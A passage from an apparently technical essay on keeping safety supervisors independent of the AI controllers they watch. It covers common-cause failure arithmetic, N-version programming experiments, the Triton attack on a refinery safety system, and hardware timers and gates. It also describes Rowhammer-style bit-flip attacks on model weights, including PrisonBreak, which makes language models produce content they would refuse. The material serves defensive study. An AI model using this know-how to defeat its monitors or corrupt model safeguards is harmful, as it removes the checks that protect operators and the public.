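LeftoverLocals supports the case for narrow checks. Web browsers let pages use the GPU through WebGPU, which adds a memory check to every program before running it. Trail of Bits noted that WebGPU frameworks did not appear to have the leak. The check protected users even on GPUs whose manufacturers had not yet fixed it. The fixed database query works for the same reason, since it lets the caller fill in one blank instead of writing in a whole query language.

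The container escape also supports the sceptics' case. Containers share the host's operating system, which is large and constantly used by every customer's program. Wiz concludes from its findings that containers are not a strong barrier. Its advice to assume that any component may have a vulnerability is close to the sceptics' view, but Wiz recommends that operators respond by adding at least one stronger layer between customers, such as virtualisation.

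The flaw in the vGPU software limits this reply. Virtual machines separate customers well when each has its own hardware, but sharing one GPU among several virtual machines requires additional complicated software, and a critical flaw in that software can undo the separation. An operator can avoid the software by giving each virtual machine a whole GPU, but this costs more. Similarly, a program could get out of OpenShell, software whose only purpose was to isolate agents.

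A good protective layer needs as little power as possible, as well as being small and isolated. The management controller is far smaller than the server and the operating system can't interfere with it, but these protections aren't sufficient because it has a network connection and complete control over the machine. The interpreter around the assistant's tools, for example, should be able to refuse a refund but not issue one.

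Most of these flaws were in software that the model needs in order to run, which weakens the sceptics' case against safeguards. Nobody can serve a model on a GPU without a driver, so the driver's flaws are a reason to put fewer customers on each machine and update faster, not a reason to reject a supervisor. Published flaws also give a one-sided picture, because the attacks that a barrier stops are seldom reported. But the sceptics are right that whoever adds a layer must justify it, and in many cases the operator could have left something out, such as a video decoder, a public diagnostic page or the right to delete records.

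For the tank, a supervisor that reads one sensor and can only close the valve gives an attacker almost nothing new to use. If the engineers connect it to the plant's network so they can change its threshold from the office, an intruder on that network may be able to raise the threshold above 10 m.

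## Whether a supervisor survives an attack on what it supervises

The tank's supervisor only has to work when the network fails. It is worth its cost if the two rarely fail together, and an attacker will try to make them do exactly that. The chance that a dangerous command gets through is

P(both fail) = P(AI component fails) × P(supervisor misses it | AI component fails)

where the vertical bar means "given that". Suppose the network gives a dangerous command in 1 of 1,000 decisions, and the supervisor misses 1 in 100 of those commands. Both then fail in 1 of 100,000 decisions.

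The second factor, the supervisor's failure rate, has to come from the cases in which the network fails. A supervisor with an excellent record in normal operation may still miss every dangerous command if whatever misleads the network also misleads the supervisor. The second factor is then 1, so both fail in 1 of 1,000 decisions and the supervisor adds no protection.

Most real cases lie in between. Let c be the share of the network's failures whose cause also disables the supervisor, and let m be the share that the supervisor misses among the rest:

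P(supervisor misses it | AI component fails) = c + (1 − c) · m

If c is 10% and m is still 1%, the second factor is 10.9% and both fail about once in 9,200 decisions, 11 times as often as without a common cause. Making the supervisor's check a hundred times more accurate reduces this only to about once in 10,000, while halving c instead reduces it to about once in 16,800. Engineers can try to estimate c for accidents, but an attacker chooses the cause. For an attack that reaches both programs, c is 1, however rarely an accident would affect both.

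### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Having different people write the two programs might keep c small. In *N-version programming*, several teams each write a program from the same specification. The programs run side by side, and the system uses the result that most of them produce. Engineers were already relying on similar designs by the 1980s. The Airbus A310 had two programs for its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. Swedish railways used two programs to control signals, which turned red if the programs' results differed.

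The calculations behind this method usually assumed that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in 1984 and described the results in a 1986 journal article, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students wrote 27 versions of one program, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each version read simulated radar reflections and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could consult any reference book but not one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Every version got a different set of tests, so that the testing would not remove the same mistakes from all of them.

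Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. For each input, a program produced 241 yes/no results, and it failed if any of them differed from those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. Six programs never failed, and even the worst gave correct results more than 99% of the time.

However, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures were independent, the individual failure rates would imply about 126 such inputs. The test statistic was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 would have rejected independence at the 99% level. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

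In one pair of programs, the one from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and the one from Irvine failed on all of the same inputs. The Irvine program failed in fewer than 1 of 1,000 tests overall. It would have caught none of the 323 failures if it had been supervising the Virginia program, although anyone who chose it because of that record would have expected it to catch them all.

The students had not copied from each other, and all the shared faults that Knight and Leveson found in their first analysis involved both universities. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not with the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Others, when testing whether three points lie on a straight line, checked whether the angle at one point was zero and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Programs could even fail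 together because of faults that looked unrelated. This puzzled Knight and Leveson until they looked at what the programs computed for a given input instead of at the faulty lines. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports the detailed study.

The experiment started a long dispute with Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, the method's best-known advocate, and three of his former students. Knight and Leveson quote the critics' objections at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics called the programming casual and the programs small, and said that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They pointed to their own six-version experiment, in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

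Knight and Leveson's answer on that last point seems right. For a voting system, it matters whether programs fail on the same input, but the UCLA team had counted identical faults without testing whether failures were independent. Their 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left less room for the versions to differ. Researchers also rejected independence in a later NASA experiment with 20 versions and 921,000 inputs, and one of the critics took part in it. The critics had a point about size, although it applies equally to their own program of about 1,300 lines. We can infer little from any of these experiments about a system with a million lines. Michael Lyu, another of the critics, still described the correlation of faults as debatable in a later study with Cai and Vouk, *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

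Using several versions still reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's data. A single program failed in about 1 in 1,400 tests on average, while a group of three that voted failed in about 1 in 25,000. If the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed in about 1 in a million. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the reliability that aircraft need.

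A supervisor of the Simplex kind has an advantage here because it solves a different problem from the network's. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder for everybody. Working out whether the water could pass 10 m avoids most of what makes it difficult to control the inflow well, so the supervisor should share fewer hard parts with the network. This is plausible, but Knight and Leveson's experiment did not test it. The two programs can also share a wrong premise. If the engineers trained the network in a simulation of the old pump and calculated the supervisor's threshold for the same pump, installing a larger pump makes both wrong at the same time.

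Cost used to be the main obstacle to writing many versions of a program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment again now that language models write code cheaply. But students 3,000 miles apart made the same mistakes, so it isn't safe to assume that 27 programs from one language model will make different ones.

### One level sensor for two programs

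An attacker can defeat the network and the supervisor without touching either. Suppose both read the same level sensor, and an intruder makes it report 0.5 m too little. The network opens the valve, which is a sensible response to the reading it gets. The supervisor still switches at a reading of 9.1 m, but by then the water is really at 9.6 m. In the worst case, full inflow continues for the minute until the next check and the three minutes that the valve takes to close:

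9.6 + 0.2 × (1 + 3) = 10.4 m

The water rises 0.4 m above the limit although both programs and the valve work as designed. Attestation would not reveal anything, since nobody has altered any code.

Engineers can program the supervisor to check whether its readings are physically plausible. If the outlet can only drain the tank slowly, a reading that drops by half a metre in a minute must be false. This check catches a clumsy intruder, but one who lowers the reading by an extra 2 cm a minute produces the same half-metre error in 25 minutes.

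A second sensor gives more protection, because the supervisor can use the higher reading for the upper limit and the lower reading for the lower limit. An intruder who wants to cause a flood then has to falsify both sensors. However, one sensor stuck at a high reading will keep the valve shut. With three sensors, the supervisor can use the middle reading, which a single false sensor cannot move outside the range of the other two.

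Extra sensors help less if they are all the same model on the same network, because an intruder who can falsify one can probably falsify the rest. An intruder can't use the network to reach a float switch, which opens an electrical contact when the water lifts it. If the engineers wire the switch directly to the valve, it acts at once, so they don't have to allow for the minute between checks. They can mount it at 9.4 m, and the water will stop at 10 m even if every electronic sensor in the plant is wrong.

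### The attack on a refinery's safety controller

In 2017, attackers targeted the supervising system at a refinery in Saudi Arabia, which E&E News identifies as Petro Rabigh. Refineries have a *safety instrumented system*, a set of controllers that shut the process down when conditions become unsafe. This one used Schneider Electric's Triconex controllers. Neither the safety system nor the controllers running the refinery used AI, but supporters of supervision recommend the same arrangement for AI systems. The malware became known as Triton. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022), written for the research organisation MITRE, calls it the first publicly reported malware aimed at a safety system.

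The attackers had been in the company's office network for at least a year before they reached the safety system, according to Jeffries and colleagues. E&E News traces their first foothold to a badly configured firewall. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reports that they moved from the office computers to the plant's network and then to the workstation that engineers use to program the safety controllers.

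The controllers have a physical key switch, and the malware could install itself only if the switch was set to "PROGRAM", according to the US government advisory *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)*, from ICS-CERT. So somebody must have left it there while the plant was running. The malware then used a previously unknown flaw in the controller's firmware to gain full privileges and rewrite the firmware in memory. Measured boot would have missed this change because it happened after startup.

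A check inside the safety controllers stopped the attack. Each controller compares the program code held by its redundant processing units. Packet Storm's *Hackers use Triton malware to shut down plant, industrial systems* quotes FireEye, the security company that investigated, as saying that the code failed this comparison and the controllers shut the plant down safely. According to a report circulated by InfoSec News, a flaw in the attackers' own code exposed them, so the refinery was also lucky. Because the check looks for differences between units, an intruder who changed all of them in the same way might have passed it.

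The Triton malware caused its first shutdown in June 2017, and the refinery blamed a mechanical fault. On the evening of 4 August, two emergency shutdown systems activated again while engineers in the control room saw nothing unusual, according to SEJ's *The Inside Story Of The World's Most Dangerous Malware*. The owners called in investigators only after this second incident. US prosecutors later charged a programmer at a Russian defence research institute. They allege that he and others designed Triton to make the plant run unsafely while it appeared to run normally, according to the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*.

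Disabling a safety system harms nobody while the process runs normally. The attackers would also have needed a way to make the process go wrong. In the formula, they were raising the second factor to 1 before working on the first. This order helps an attacker because a disabled supervisor produces no symptoms. Someone who had disabled it unnoticed could have waited months for an ordinary accident.

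The case supports both sides. The safety controllers ran their own code on separate processors from the ones that ran the refinery, but attackers still reached them because the safety network was not properly cut off from the rest and the key was in the wrong position. However, the controllers failed safely. The refinery lost production and money, but nobody was hurt. *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping* (Miller, Brubaker and colleagues, 2019) confirmed that the same attackers had entered a second facility, so a plant can't dismiss the attempt as a one-off.

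### A chip that times the controller

Triton's attackers could rewrite the safety controller because it was programmable over a network. Hardware designers have proposed several ways to put all or part of the supervisor where no software can change it.

*S3A* (2012) describes the Secure System Simplex Architecture, which puts the fallback controller, the logic that decides when to switch to it, and a monitor on a trusted chip next to the ordinary computer that runs the complex controller. The prototype uses an *FPGA*, a chip whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture. The trusted chip checks whether the complex controller's commands are safe and also monitors a side channel, the time each run of the control program takes. If an intruder adds code, the program runs longer, and the chip hands control to the fallback controller before the added code gives a dangerous command.

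This uses a side channel, usually a weakness, as a defence. It needs a model of how long the program should take, and the program's running time has to be consistent enough for the model to be useful. If the program always takes between 850 and 900 microseconds, malicious code that adds another 100 will push every run above the normal range. But if normal runs take anywhere from 300 to 900 microseconds, the same code can go undetected in runs that would otherwise take less than 800.

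The method suits a small neural network such as the tank's well, because the network performs the same multiplications whatever the water level is, so its timing should hardly vary. But the monitor cannot detect a changed weight, since multiplying by a wrong number takes as long as multiplying by the right one. The switching logic still has to catch the resulting command. The method would suit a language model badly, because its running time depends on the length of its answer.

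*S3A* lists other limits. The trusted chip's circuits must be correct, the FPGA must not be reconfigurable during operation, and engineers have to design the system around this arrangement from the start. The original Simplex idea also protects only against states identified in advance as unsafe. Monitoring timing extends this protection a little, because it can reveal an intruder who hasn't done anything unsafe yet.

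### Restarts that an intruder cannot prevent

Another approach is to assume that an intruder will get in and limit how long he can stay. Restarting a computer from a copy of its software in read-only memory removes anything an intruder has placed in working memory, including changed weights, and also clears accidental bit flips. But an intruder who controls the computer can normally cancel a planned restart.

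*Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (2017) solves this with a separate timer. In the prototype, the timer is a simple microcontroller with a wire to the computer's restart pin. After each restart, it accepts one instruction, which sets the time of the next restart, and ignores later attempts to change it. It has no other connection to the processor, so malware cannot stop it.

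Each restart begins with a short protected period. The computer loads its trusted software and switches off its outside connections so that nobody can attack it. While the fallback controller runs, trusted code measures the state of the machine and works out how long the machine could stay safe if an intruder took over the moment the period ended. The code sets the timer to that interval. The computer then reconnects and starts the complex controller. *Securing Real-Time Internet-of-Things* (2017) illustrates this with a drone that an intruder steers towards a forbidden zone. The timer runs out before the drone arrives, and after the restart the fallback controller can bring it back.

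The tank's figures show how the interval depends on the state. Suppose a restart takes one minute, the valve stays where it is in the meantime, and it then needs the usual three minutes to close. In the worst case the intruder opens it fully at once. If L is the water level in metres at the end of the protected period, and the sensor is accurate, the longest safe interval in minutes is

T = (10 − L) / 0.2 − 4

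The computer may run for six minutes before the next restart when the level is 8 m, but only one minute when it is 9 m. At 9.2 m, T is zero, so the fallback controller has to keep control until the level falls.

The guarantee covers the water level, not the computer's security. *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (2022) points out that in the worst case an intruder controls the system for the whole time between restarts and can return through the same flaw after each one. The water would then stay below 10 m all day even though the intruder controlled the system most of the time. The same study describes a lower-overhead variant that restarts the computer only when it crashes, but a careful intruder will avoid crashing it.

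Frequent restarts also interrupt service. With a six-minute interval and a one-minute restart, the network is unavailable for at least one minute in seven. The method also relies on physical processes being slow. Water takes minutes to rise, but an intruder on the customer-service assistant's server can copy thousands of records in seconds, and a restart can't undo that.

### A gate that checks every job

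The third design, from *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026), sits between the processor and its accelerator and addresses a problem that neither a timer nor a restart solves. The processor sets up a job by writing the addresses of the inputs, weights and output, and the sizes of the matrices, into the accelerator's registers one at a time. The last write starts the job. The accelerator runs whatever is in the registers, so malware in the driver can change an address or resend an old job.

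El-Hadedy puts a gate into the circuits of an FPGA, as the processor's only route to those registers. A separate computer, which he calls the *authority*, decides which jobs are allowed. It encrypts the complete list of 12 register writes, adds a tag that reveals any change, and gives each job a number higher than the last. The processor can pass the sealed job on but cannot edit it. The gate then

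1. holds the whole job back until it has checked the tag;
2. rejects the job unless its number is higher than any number it has accepted before;
3. records the number as used;
4. writes the 12 values into the registers itself.

In the last two steps, the gate uses up the number first, so nobody can resend a job that broke off halfway.

Several earlier designs check each write separately and pass it on. El-Hadedy tested this approach in a software model by taking 1,000 pairs of approved jobs and delivering the first part of one followed by the rest of the other, with the break at each of the 11 possible places. Every write was authentic, so checks on individual writes let them through. In 8,000 of the 11,000 attempts, the accelerator started a job that nobody had approved. In the other 3,000, the mixture happened to equal an approved job. With the check on the whole job, no write got through.

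He then built the gate on a small board that ran a language model with 30 layers. One run of the model takes 210 jobs, so 100 runs produced 21,000 approved jobs, and the gate released all of them. It released none of the 14,700 bad jobs. Of these, 12,600 had a change in one place, such as an address, a size or the tag, and 2,100 were exact copies of jobs that had already run. After every rejection, the next approved job went through without a restart, so an attacker can't use bad jobs to jam the gate.

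A sealed job takes about 13 microseconds to start, compared with about 3 for a direct start. The difference is 0.5% to 1.4% of the time the accelerator spends on a job. These figures exclude the time the authority needs to seal each job and send it over the network. El-Hadedy did not measure that time, which could easily be longer than the difference in start times.

The tests repeated a few kinds of attack many times, so 14,700 is weaker evidence than it sounds. A mathematical proof on the gate's design code is stronger evidence. It covers every possible sequence of inputs and shows that the gate never writes to the accelerator without a valid tag and a new number. El-Hadedy also planted 12 faults in the design, one at a time, and the proof failed each time, as it should. The proof assumes the cipher works and does not cover the finished circuit. El-Hadedy, the sole author, has not published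 the design files, so others cannot yet repeat the proof in full.

The design depends on three strong assumptions. The authority must be honest, since the gate releases whatever the authority approves. Trusted software must load the gate's key at startup. Ordinary software must be unable to reset or reconfigure the FPGA, because a reset erases the key and the record of used numbers. On the board that El-Hadedy used, software on the processor can do both unless the product's manufacturer prevents it, and the prototype does not prevent it.

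The gate also does not protect the data. It fixes the address of the weights but does not check the weights stored there, so if an intruder changes one in memory, the gate still approves the job and the result is wrong. GPU confidential computing protects the data and could be used with the gate. For the tank, the gate would guarantee that the network's calculation starts as approved, but it does not check whether the valve should open, so the plant still needs its supervisor.

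### What to separate first

Engineers with a limited budget should probably start with the sensors, because all the other measures depend on them. If the sensor in the restart design reads 0.5 m low, the trusted code receives a reading of 8 m when the true level is 8.5 m. It then allows six minutes, and the water can reach 10.5 m. This argument is based on arithmetic rather than recorded attacks, but it seems hard to refute, and a float switch costs little.

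A separate processor comes next, provided nobody can reprogram it from the network. Triton is the best evidence for that condition. The refinery had bought separate controllers but lost much of their protection because attackers could reach them over the network and a key had been left in the position that allows reprogramming. The tank's supervisor could run on its own microcontroller, with a switch inside the cabinet that must be turned before anyone can change the program. Engineers would then have to walk to the tank to adjust the threshold.

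The case for a separate reset line is strong in theory, but the evidence consists of prototypes. The restart design requires that software be unable to prevent a reset, while WADJET requires that software be unable to cause one. A device that uses both needs a timer that resets everything on schedule and startup software that loads a new key into the gate after each reset. In either design, the reset line must be out of reach of the software that an intruder may control.

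Separately written code deserves the least trust as a protection on its own. Knight and Leveson's programmers had different teachers, computers and compilers but still made the same mistakes. If the plant can pay for a second program, a short one that only checks the limit is a better choice than another controller.

Jeffries and colleagues recommend protection that uses no software, such as relief valves and safety logic built from relays. An overflow pipe at 9.9 m, wide enough to carry the full inflow, shares no sensor, program or processor with the rest of the plant.

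The customer-service assistant's designers can apply the same priorities. The interpreter that checks a refund should take the price from the order database, not from the customer's e-mail, which is the one input an attacker controls completely. It should also run on a different machine from the model and be the only program with the database password. An intruder who takes over the model's server can then ask for refunds, but the interpreter will still check each request.

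## Whether hardware faults change what a model does

A model's weights stay in memory while it runs, so a change to one weight can affect every later answer. Engineers disagree about how much this matters. In some experiments, a single bit flip reduced a working model to guessing. However, developers routinely round a language model's billions of weights from 16 bits to 8 or fewer with little loss of accuracy. Some engineers argue that if a model tolerates small errors in all its weights at once, an error in one should make no difference.

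The two sides are mostly describing different kinds of bit flips. A flip's effect on the model depends largely on which bit of the number changes, and on whether the bit is random or chosen by an attacker.

### What one bit is worth

Many models store their weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers (FP16). The format uses one bit for the sign, five for an exponent E and ten for a fraction F, and the value is

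± 2^(E − 15) · (1 + F/1024)

For a weight of 0.5, E is 14, or 01110 in binary, and F is zero. If the top bit of the exponent flips, E becomes 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2¹⁵ = 32,768. If the lowest bit of the fraction flips instead, the weight becomes about 0.5005, an error no worse than ordinary rounding.

*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule. With the exponent bits numbered from zero, flipping bit j from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2^(2^j), and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides the number by the same amount, as long as the result is finite. The top exponent bit is 0 in every weight with magnitude below 2, which includes nearly all weights in most networks, so flipping it almost always makes the weight enormous. In bfloat16, a common training format with eight exponent bits, this flip turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

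A bit flip can't change an 8-bit integer weight nearly as much. The weight is stored as a whole number of steps from −128 to 127, and a separate scale sets the size of a step. The top bit is worth 128 steps, so a single flip can't move the weight further than that. If the largest weight in a layer is 1.0, stored as 127 steps, then 0.5 is stored as 64 steps, and flipping its top bit gives −64 steps, or about −0.5. The weight is badly wrong, but its magnitude is still smaller than that of the layer's largest weight. The scale, however, is usually a floating-point number, and a flip in its exponent would affect every weight that shares it.

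Suppose one artificial neuron in the tank's network multiplies the water level, scaled to 0.98, by a weight of 0.5 and adds the result, 0.49, to several similar terms. If a fault flips the top exponent bit of the weight, that term becomes about 32,113 and the others become negligible. The valve may then stay fully open or fully shut regardless of the sensor readings.

### Flips that an attacker causes

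Memory chips hold each bit as an electric charge that slowly leaks away, so they refresh every row of cells many times a second. Activating a row disturbs the rows beside it, and a program that activates the same rows fast enough can flip a bit in a neighbouring row before that row is next refreshed. This attack, *Rowhammer*, never writes to the victim's memory, so rules about who may write there don't prevent it.

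Early bit-flip attacks on neural networks had to find which bits to flip. Rakin, He and Fan described a way to find them in 2019, and in 2020 DeepHammer used Rowhammer to flip chosen bits in an ordinary computer's memory. *TFL* (2026), a study of attacks on language models, explains that such searches typically use gradients, which also guide training, to find the bits whose flips would increase the model's error most.

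*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) later produced the first Rowhammer flips in the memory of a separate graphics card, Nvidia's RTX A6000. This required activating a row at least 12,300 times between refreshes. A defence inside the memory detects rows with suspiciously many activations, but it appears to track only 16 rows in each bank (a section of the chip), so the attack cycled through more rows to evade it. Eight cells flipped in the four banks tested. The same method produced no flips on an A100 data-centre GPU or a laptop RTX 3080.

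They then attacked image classifiers with FP16 weights on a GPU that the attacker and victim took turns using, with ECC switched off. The attacker first finds a memory cell that flips, then frees that memory so that the victim's program stores its weights there. The attacker can't choose which weight lands on the weak cell, so the team repeated the attack 50 times for each model, shifting the victim's data by a random distance each time. The cell's position determines which bit of the weight flips. Of the four cells they used, two flipped the top exponent bit and two flipped bits of the fraction.

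A second team from the same laboratory did this damage without changing the weights. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the GPU's page tables, which record the memory each program may use. This gave them control of the whole GPU memory, including other programs' data. They then replaced a single branch instruction in cuBLAS, the Nvidia library that multiplies matrices. The table shows the share of images that five classifiers labelled correctly. For the flipped weights, it gives the worst result from 50 attempts with one exponent cell and one fraction cell.

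| Network | Undamaged | Exponent bit flipped | Fraction bit flipped | Instruction replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.7% | 0.10% | 56.6% | 0.12% |
| VGG16 | 72.2% | 0.08% | 72.2% | 0.10% |
| ResNet50 | 80.3% | 0.08% | 80.2% | 0.10% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.2% | 0.08% | 77.2% | 0.10% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.9% | 0.04% | 69.8% | 0.10% |

The classifiers choose among 1,000 categories, so guessing at random would score 0.1%. The exponent-bit attack rarely needs all 50 attempts. After two attempts the models had lost a fifth of their accuracy on average, and after eight they had lost more than 99% of it.

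The cuBLAS attack depended on choosing the right branch instruction to replace. The team replaced branch instructions at random 1,000 times over 24 hours without finding one that harmed every model. A search that first ruled out whole pages of code found one in under two hours. The attacked classifiers still ran within 7% of their normal speed and their weights were intact, so checking the weights would not have detected the attack.

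### Chosen and random flips in language models

According to *TFL*, an attack named SBFA severely damaged models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families with one bit flip each. Another, PrisonBreak, needed fewer than 25 bit flips to make models produce harmful content that they would otherwise refuse. A third, SilentStriker, makes answers wrong but keeps them fluent. This last kind is probably the worst for the customer-service assistant, because a fluent but false account of the returns policy could go unnoticed for weeks, while customers would report gibberish within minutes.

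An attacker normally needs a copy of a model to choose which bits to flip, but many companies build their products on models that anyone can download. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) tested whether flips chosen on a public language model also work on models derived from it that process both images and text. Flipping the same bits in the derived models, without a new search, cut their accuracy by at least half in the configurations tested. A company that builds on a public model may therefore get less protection than it expects from keeping its final weights secret.

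Random flips are much less dangerous, though not harmless. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) simulated them in OPT-125M, a small language model with 8-bit weights. Each trial flipped 3 in every 10,000 bits, or roughly 200,000 bits across the about 85 million weights in the affected layers. The study measured the damage by *perplexity*, which is low when the model predicts text well. Perplexity stayed close to normal in most of the 500 trials. In 26 trials it rose above 100, which the study counted as a catastrophic failure, and the highest value was 6,442.

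The model usually survives 200,000 random errors, but the study traced catastrophic failures to individual bits that could each cause one alone. The 128-step limit on an 8-bit weight therefore doesn't rule out a single point of failure.

The risk from one random flip is probably higher with FP16 weights. Lin and colleagues cite an earlier simulation, Terminal Brain Damage, in which almost half the weights of the image classifiers tested were vulnerable to a flip in the top exponent bit. Each FP16 weight has one such bit out of 16, so a random flip would have about a 3% chance of causing serious damage. This is a rough estimate, and the figure for a large language model may be quite different.

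### Faults that nobody intends

Accidental faults matter most in training, where thousands of chips work together for months and an error can pass into the final weights. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta's report that silent data corruption caused six unplanned interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs, or one every nine days. That is consistent with Google's estimate, also cited in the paper, of one event every week or two while it trained its Gemini models.

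At Meta's rate, a single GPU would have one event about every 390 years. A provider that runs the customer-service assistant on eight GPUs would expect one about every 50 years. Both intervals would be shorter if some corruption went unnoticed.

Ma and colleagues studied the effects of such faults using 15 machines from a cloud provider, all of which had failed its tests because of silent corruption. They trained the same model simultaneously on a faulty machine and a healthy one, using a compiler that fixed the order of every operation. Any two healthy machines then gave identical results, so every difference came from the fault.

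Three machines showed no errors when the team compared the output of individual layers, while the worst machine got 2.9% of the values in one type of layer wrong. Errors tended to come in bursts, and some values were wrong by a factor of more than 100. Even so, the total error in the gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's size at any training step.

During the initial training, the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) stayed close to normal on the faulty machines, which supports the view that faults have little effect on networks. But the weights gradually drifted away from those on the healthy machine. When the team later trained models for specific tasks, most faulty machines produced models about as good as the healthy machine's. On some, though, the loss suddenly jumped, and in a few cases this ruined the model. The 15 faulty machines had all failed a test beforehand,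 so the study doesn't show how common such faults are.

Xia and colleagues injected faults into two small language models during training to see which ones do lasting harm. In the models' *attention* step, each word has three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The model compares a word's query with the keys of earlier words to set each one's weight, then combines their values using those weights. The team corrupted 100,000 numbers in 1% of the training steps. Faults in the values caused large jumps in the loss that then faded. Faults in the queries and keys hardly moved the loss at first but did the most damage by the end of training.

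An operator who watches the loss would notice faults whose effects fade but could miss those whose effects last. The injected faults were heavy and the models had fewer than 140 million weights, so the size of the effect may not be the same in larger models.

### What error-correcting memory misses

ECC catches most accidental flips in memory, and a small example shows both how it works and how it fails. Suppose a memory stores four data bits at positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, and three check bits at positions 1, 2 and 4. Each check bit makes the number of ones in its group even:

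- group 1 contains positions 1, 3, 5 and 7;
- group 2 contains positions 2, 3, 6 and 7;
- group 4 contains positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

An eighth bit makes the total number of ones even. If bit 6 flips, groups 2 and 4 become odd. Since 2 + 4 = 6, the memory flips bit 6 back. If bits 3 and 7 both flip, only group 4 becomes odd, but the total stays even. A single flip can't cause this, so the memory reports an error it cannot repair.

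If bits 1, 3 and 7 flip, groups 1 and 4 become odd, and so does the total. A single flip of bit 5 would give the same result, so the memory flips bit 5, which was correct, and reports a successful repair with four bits now wrong.

Early GPU attacks flipped too few bits for this to matter, and Nvidia recommended ECC as the main defence. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) then activated the rows beside the victim row up to 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer had. With ECC off, an A6000 produced about 114,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 in the first attack. Across four GPU models, 387 of the 16-byte blocks they examined had two flips and two blocks had three.

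With ECC switched on in the A6000, the researchers caused 94 errors that the card detected but couldn't repair, and one triple bit flip that it miscorrected without an alarm. The detected errors came about once an hour, and each one stopped every program on the GPU until a reset. The researchers estimated that a cloud operator would lose about 5.5 hours of service a day as a result. Programs could also keep using the corrupted data for up to 10 milliseconds after the card detected an error, which was long enough to take over the host.

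Nvidia issued a notice on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, says Nvidia advises operators to leave ECC on but not rely on it alone, and to switch on the IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a GPU can reach. Nvidia says the IOMMU can block or substantially limit the takeover of the host. It stops the 10-millisecond method as the team demonstrated it, but the team took over the host even with the IOMMU on by using the undetected triple flip.

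The danger is greatest for people who share workstation cards. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reports that most of 25 cards with GDDR6, a common type of graphics memory, were vulnerable to related attacks. GPUThor caused no bit flips on the cards its team tested that use HBM, the stacked memory in data-centre GPUs such as the H100, or on newer GDDR6 cards. Confidential computing also helps because it gives each GPU to a single virtual machine, which prevents another customer's program from putting data next to the assistant's weights in memory.

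On an A6000, ECC takes 6.25% of the memory and slows AI programs by 3% to 10%. GPUBreach reports that two cloud providers left it off by default on such cards. These savings are small compared with the harm an attacker can do to an unprotected card, so they are a weak reason to leave ECC off when strangers share the provider's cards.

### Checksums, repeated work and health tests

A *checksum* is a short fingerprint of the weights. The operator computes it when loading the model, then recomputes it at intervals and compares the results. If a GPU holds 60 GB of weights and can read 3,000 GB a second, a complete check takes about 20 milliseconds, so one check a minute uses 0.03% of the GPU's time. The check finds any changed weight, including one that ECC has miscorrected, but up to a minute late. On the tank, the supervisor has to handle whatever the network does in that minute. Like ECC,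 a checksum of the weights can't catch errors in the arithmetic.

Running a calculation twice and comparing the results catches arithmetic errors but doubles the work. The second run should use another chip, since a permanently defective circuit may give the same wrong answer both times. The comparison also misses a corrupted weight if both runs read it.

Repeating only the vulnerable parts takes much less computation. Xia and colleagues recompute the queries and keys, because faults there are hard to notice later, and compare 128-bit fingerprints of the two results. For the rest of the forward calculation, they compare workers with one another to detect abnormally large numbers. Small gradients have zeros in their upper exponent bits, so flipping one of those bits makes the gradient huge. The researchers therefore multiply gradients by a suitable power of two, which turns some of those zeros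 into ones. A flip there then makes the number smaller, which does little harm. The three measures together slowed training by 1.65% to 6.76%, and models trained with them under heavy fault injection still learned normally, whereas unprotected training failed.

*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* describes a method that recomputes the latest training step only when an update to the weights looks abnormal. The method worked on models with up to 1.3 billion weights, but it misses faults that don't produce an abnormal update.

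Health tests are meant to find faulty machines rather than faulty results. The cloud provider that supplied the 15 faulty machines tests each machine when it arrives and whenever a customer returns it. The tests include a short training run whose correct results the provider already knows. The provider can't test a machine while a customer is using it, and a large training run may occupy one for months. Some of the 15 passed the tests at first and began to fail only after they had been used to train models.

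Operators of a shared GPU can also monitor how often ECC corrects errors. A sudden rise may mean that a memory chip is failing or that someone is hammering it. GPUThor reports that the counter on the tested card became unreliable after a few thousand errors, so operators need an alarm that goes off well before then.

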